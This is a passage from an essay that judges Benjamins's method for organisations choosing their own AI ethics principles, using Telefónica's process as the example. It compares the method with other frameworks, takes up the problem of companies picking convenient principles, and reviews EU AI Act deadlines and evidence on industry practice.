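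Telefónica could start by publishing how many cases ended at each level and how many led to a change in the product. It presumably has some of this information, since it logged the forms partly for statistics. A year without any stopped projects could mean that the designs were good or that nobody looked hard enough. Comparing the original assessments with problems found after launch would help to tell the difference.

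## How much should organisations decide for themselves?

Many companies have published AI principles without showing what those principles changed. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, give five explanations for the gap between principles and practice. Engineers tend to look for physical harm from a single product, while much of the damage may be social or economic and come from many systems acting together. Responsibility is also unclear. Engineers answer for product quality and managers for revenue, and the ethicists a company consults may have no real say.

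The other explanations concern how people work. Experts from different fields talk past each other, since an engineer has to pick some measure of justice while a social scientist may propose changing the economic system. Companies often separate the staff who think about consequences from those who build the product, so a compliance team may ban a system the engineers could have fixed. There are also too many tools for responsible AI, and few people have tested which ones work.

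In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools of this kind they found into a grid of five ethical principles by seven stages of development. The tools clustered around explaining a finished model's results during testing. Very few dealt with what happens to people once a system is in use.

Most of the tools also came with little help on how to use them, and those with open-source code often required a lot of skill. Some tools could mislead people. Morley and colleagues describe a lender that rejects a mortgage application because of the applicant's gender. An explanation tool could give the lender several changes that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income, and the lender could cite one without mentioning gender.

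### Six tests for a framework

Schiff and colleagues say a useful framework should be broad, operationalizable, flexible, iterative, guided and participatory. They think impact assessments can meet these criteria. Their main example is IEEE 7010, a standard they helped develop for assessing AI's effects on well-being. Benjamins's article is only five pages, so it seems fairer to judge it together with the companion paper and Telefónica's method.

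Benjamins's framework does worst on breadth. Schiff and colleagues want a framework to consider effects across social and economic life, and IEEE 7010 covers twelve areas, including work, community and the environment. Benjamins's procedure starts by removing issues, and an organisation that chooses only AI-specific principles removes more. This makes the list manageable, but nobody in the organisation then has to think about the issues left out.

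"Operationalizable" means that the framework turns principles into specific actions and names the people responsible for those actions. Telefónica's method does this through its questionnaire and levels of escalation, but the three steps in the companion paper end with a list of principles.

The framework's main strength is its flexibility. An airline, an insurer and a public body can follow the same steps and choose different principles.

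Benjamins wants companies to keep monitoring their AI systems after launch, but his procedure includes no guidance on when they should reconsider their principles. A company that chose its principles in 2020 for models that sort customers might need different ones for an agent that spends the company's money.

The guidance is easy to follow, which matters given what Morley and colleagues found. But Schiff and colleagues also ask for public evidence that a framework works, and Telefónica has published almost none. Schiff and colleagues admit that guidance is the hardest part for impact assessments too, because no table can match every possible harm to a remedy.

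The framework fails the last test, participation, which requires involving people from several disciplines and those the system may affect, especially the public. Telefónica's expert group includes people from several disciplines, but customers, job applicants and benefit claimants have no part in choosing or applying the principles.

### Two alternatives

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) focus on those people. They take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either, because they are valuable in such different ways. Choosing between equal error rates and equally reliable scores for COMPAS may be an example. Chang had a single person's choices in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power.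 They conclude that developers can't settle such choices with mathematics alone.

They want developers to seek feedback in four parts of their work:

- deciding what the system is for and whom it should serve
- choosing what information it uses
- deciding what counts as working well
- fitting it into an institution that can oversee it.

They particularly value dissent because it can reveal that the aim was wrong from the start. If people still disagree, "the option of not designing the system should be preserved". With SyRI, this would have given residents of the targeted neighbourhoods a say before the projects began, rather than leaving campaigners to go to court afterwards.

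There is some evidence that a company would probably end up with a different list of priorities if it asked outsiders as well as its own staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the American public. The public gave more priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than the practitioners did.

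The disadvantage of including more people is the effort it takes. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between including enough people to make a decision legitimate and reaching a decision at all. They focus on safety-critical systems and important public infrastructure, where the effort is easier to justify. Telefónica could hardly consult people about every model that offers discounts, but it could ask a panel of customers once whether loyal customers should pay more.

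Tiell and Pesce Ares (2022) propose a lighter method in *Principles to practice*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They set out "value spectrums", each of which puts one aim ahead of another, such as collecting relevant data rather than everything possible, or modelling groups of customers rather than individuals. A product team discusses where on the spectrum its decision should fall.

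Choosing a position on Tiell and Pesce Ares's scales makes a team say what it would give up, which a list of principles doesn't. The weakness is that they consider the final position less important than the discussion behind it, when the position matters more to people the system harms. The scales can also be too simple. Tiell and Pesce Ares prefer models that developers retrain to static ones, but don't mention the extra testing that retraining requires.

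For an organisation that has no AI principles yet, Benjamins's procedure is simpler than either alternative. A small insurer could probably work through it in a few meetings and finish with a short list of principles. It could then use the spectrums to rank them, and consult more widely only about the systems that could do the most harm.

The article seems to have had a modest influence. The 2024 review *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* summarises it briefly, and Tiell and Pesce Ares discuss similar topics without mentioning it. When Benjamins recommended a method to companies in his answers to MIT Sloan Management Review, he named Responsible AI by Design.

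### Choosing the convenient principles

The main objection to letting organisations choose their own principles is that they can choose the ones that constrain them least. A company planning large layoffs can classify the future of work as a matter for governments, and one whose best-selling model is impossible to explain can decide that explainability matters little in its sector. Morley and colleagues point out that AI principles have no legal force, so nothing prevents a company from switching to a more convenient set later. They use Floridi's term "ethics shopping" for picking principles to justify what one already does.

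In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) explains why principles have worked better in medicine than in AI. Doctors broadly share the aim of helping patients and have a duty to put patients' interests first. They can draw on long-established professional norms, and on ethics committees and other institutions that turn principles into practice. Negligent doctors can lose their licence. AI developers have no equivalent aims, norms, institutions or penalties, and a company's main duty is to its shareholders. Signing a code without enforceable obligations therefore "costs developers nothing", but it improves their reputation and gives politicians a reason not to regulate.

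Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical conduct unless organisations made it part of their culture and actively enforced it. This suggests that choosing principles is not enough, but it gives some support to a method like Telefónica's, provided that somebody checks the answers.

Organisations can make convenient technical choices too. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Since no useful test can satisfy every fairness criterion, a developer who tries enough criteria will often find one that the model passes.

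Schiff and colleagues are more charitable about motives. They describe a company as a set of competing groups, some of which care about ethics and others about profit or appearances. If so, a published principle can be useful even when the directors adopted it for show. Employees can cite it when they object to a product, though it won't protect them if the directors ignore the objection.

### The case for leaving some choices to companies

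Benjamins never suggested that companies should replace governments. In *From AI Principles to Responsible AI*, he also left it to governments to address the problem of public services relying on AI from a few large companies without knowing whether it was biased. His example was the Los Angeles police using Amazon's face recognition.

One reason to leave the remaining choices to companies is that law is slow. Tiell and Pesce Ares say that regulators struggle to keep up with digital change, so a company that complies perfectly may still cause serious harm. Both worked at Accenture, which sells advice to such companies, but the European Union's experience supports their claim. The European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, and the rules for many high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. A company that bought recruitment software in the meantime had to decide for itself how carefully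 to test it.

Law is also general. A legislator can require "appropriate" accuracy, but can't work out in advance how many mistakes are tolerable in each product. A company with a method should also find it easier to comply when a law is passed. If it already keeps a register of its AI systems, it can check which ones the law covers without first having to find out what it uses.

These are good reasons for companies to have a method, but the objection about convenience still stands, and Benjamins partly concedes it. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that organisations with mature programmes will probably act on the failures they detect, but that this is "not a guarantee, especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model".

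His answers also differ on what should happen when a company finds a harm it can't reduce. In one, he says the company must make an explicit, risk-based decision about whether to continue. In another, it should keep the system out of production. The first leaves the decision with the people who would profit from continuing. The second is a much better safeguard, but somebody still has to enforce it.

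### What companies do

Deng and colleagues have gathered the broadest evidence on how companies carry out their commitments. They reviewed 161 studies of industry practice published up to August 2025. Most were small. The 106 that used interviews averaged 27 participants, and the 28 that used surveys averaged 201.

Practice has improved. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so after a public scandal. From 2023, more developers described established testing procedures and specialist jobs. Some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and the practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

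However, more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The teams doing it are short of staff and have to fit their checks into product developers' deadlines. Managers often resist employees' efforts when they would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups find the work even harder than large technology companies do.

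That figure is a share of studies, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect their principles. People who work on responsible AI may also be more likely than others to think it needs a bigger budget. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Only two used controlled experiments, so the literature is much more informative about what employees experience than about whether their work prevents harm. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, though the review's conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

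The review also covers four studies that compared how practitioners rank different principles, and privacy consistently came first. Deng and colleagues connect this to privacy law, and European practitioners often said they had learned about the subject through the General Data Protection Regulation. This suggests that companies pay more attention to a principle when a regulator can enforce it.

But a law may produce little more than paperwork. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but assigned no one who knew how to do it.

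### What the AI Act decides

The European Union's AI Act takes some choices away from organisations. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus law, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems and added new bans, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

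| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on certain kinds of social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | 2 December 2026, under the provisional deal |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as in employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |

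The high-risk areas come from the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, and the date for the new ban comes from AI CERTs. Leaseurope, a trade association, confirms both high-risk dates. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the deadline for the listed uses moved back 16 months but the duties, including risk management and human oversight, stayed the same. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they mainly gave Brussels more time.

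From December 2027, the AI Act will require a company building a recruiting tool like Amazon's in Europe to examine its training data for bias. Until then, the company must obey discrimination and data protection law, but otherwise decides for itself how thoroughly to test. The Act also lists tools that predict reoffending as high-risk, and bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality. A model that chooses which phone customers get a discount isn't on the high-risk list, so it is largely up to the company whether older customers should pay more.

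Even for high-risk uses, the Act leaves many decisions to companies. It requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify which criterion of fairness to use. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the company that provides the system is the first to judge whether it is. Dobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that the Commission's proposal left precise technical solutions partly "at the discretion of the provider". According to Orrick, the 2026 amendments also give companies broader legal permission to process personal data to detect bias. This eases the conflict between privacy and fairness, but companies still have to decide whether to collect the data.

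For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance, much as Telefónica's product managers fill in their own questionnaire. The difference is that a public authority can demand the documents and fine the provider if it has broken the rules.
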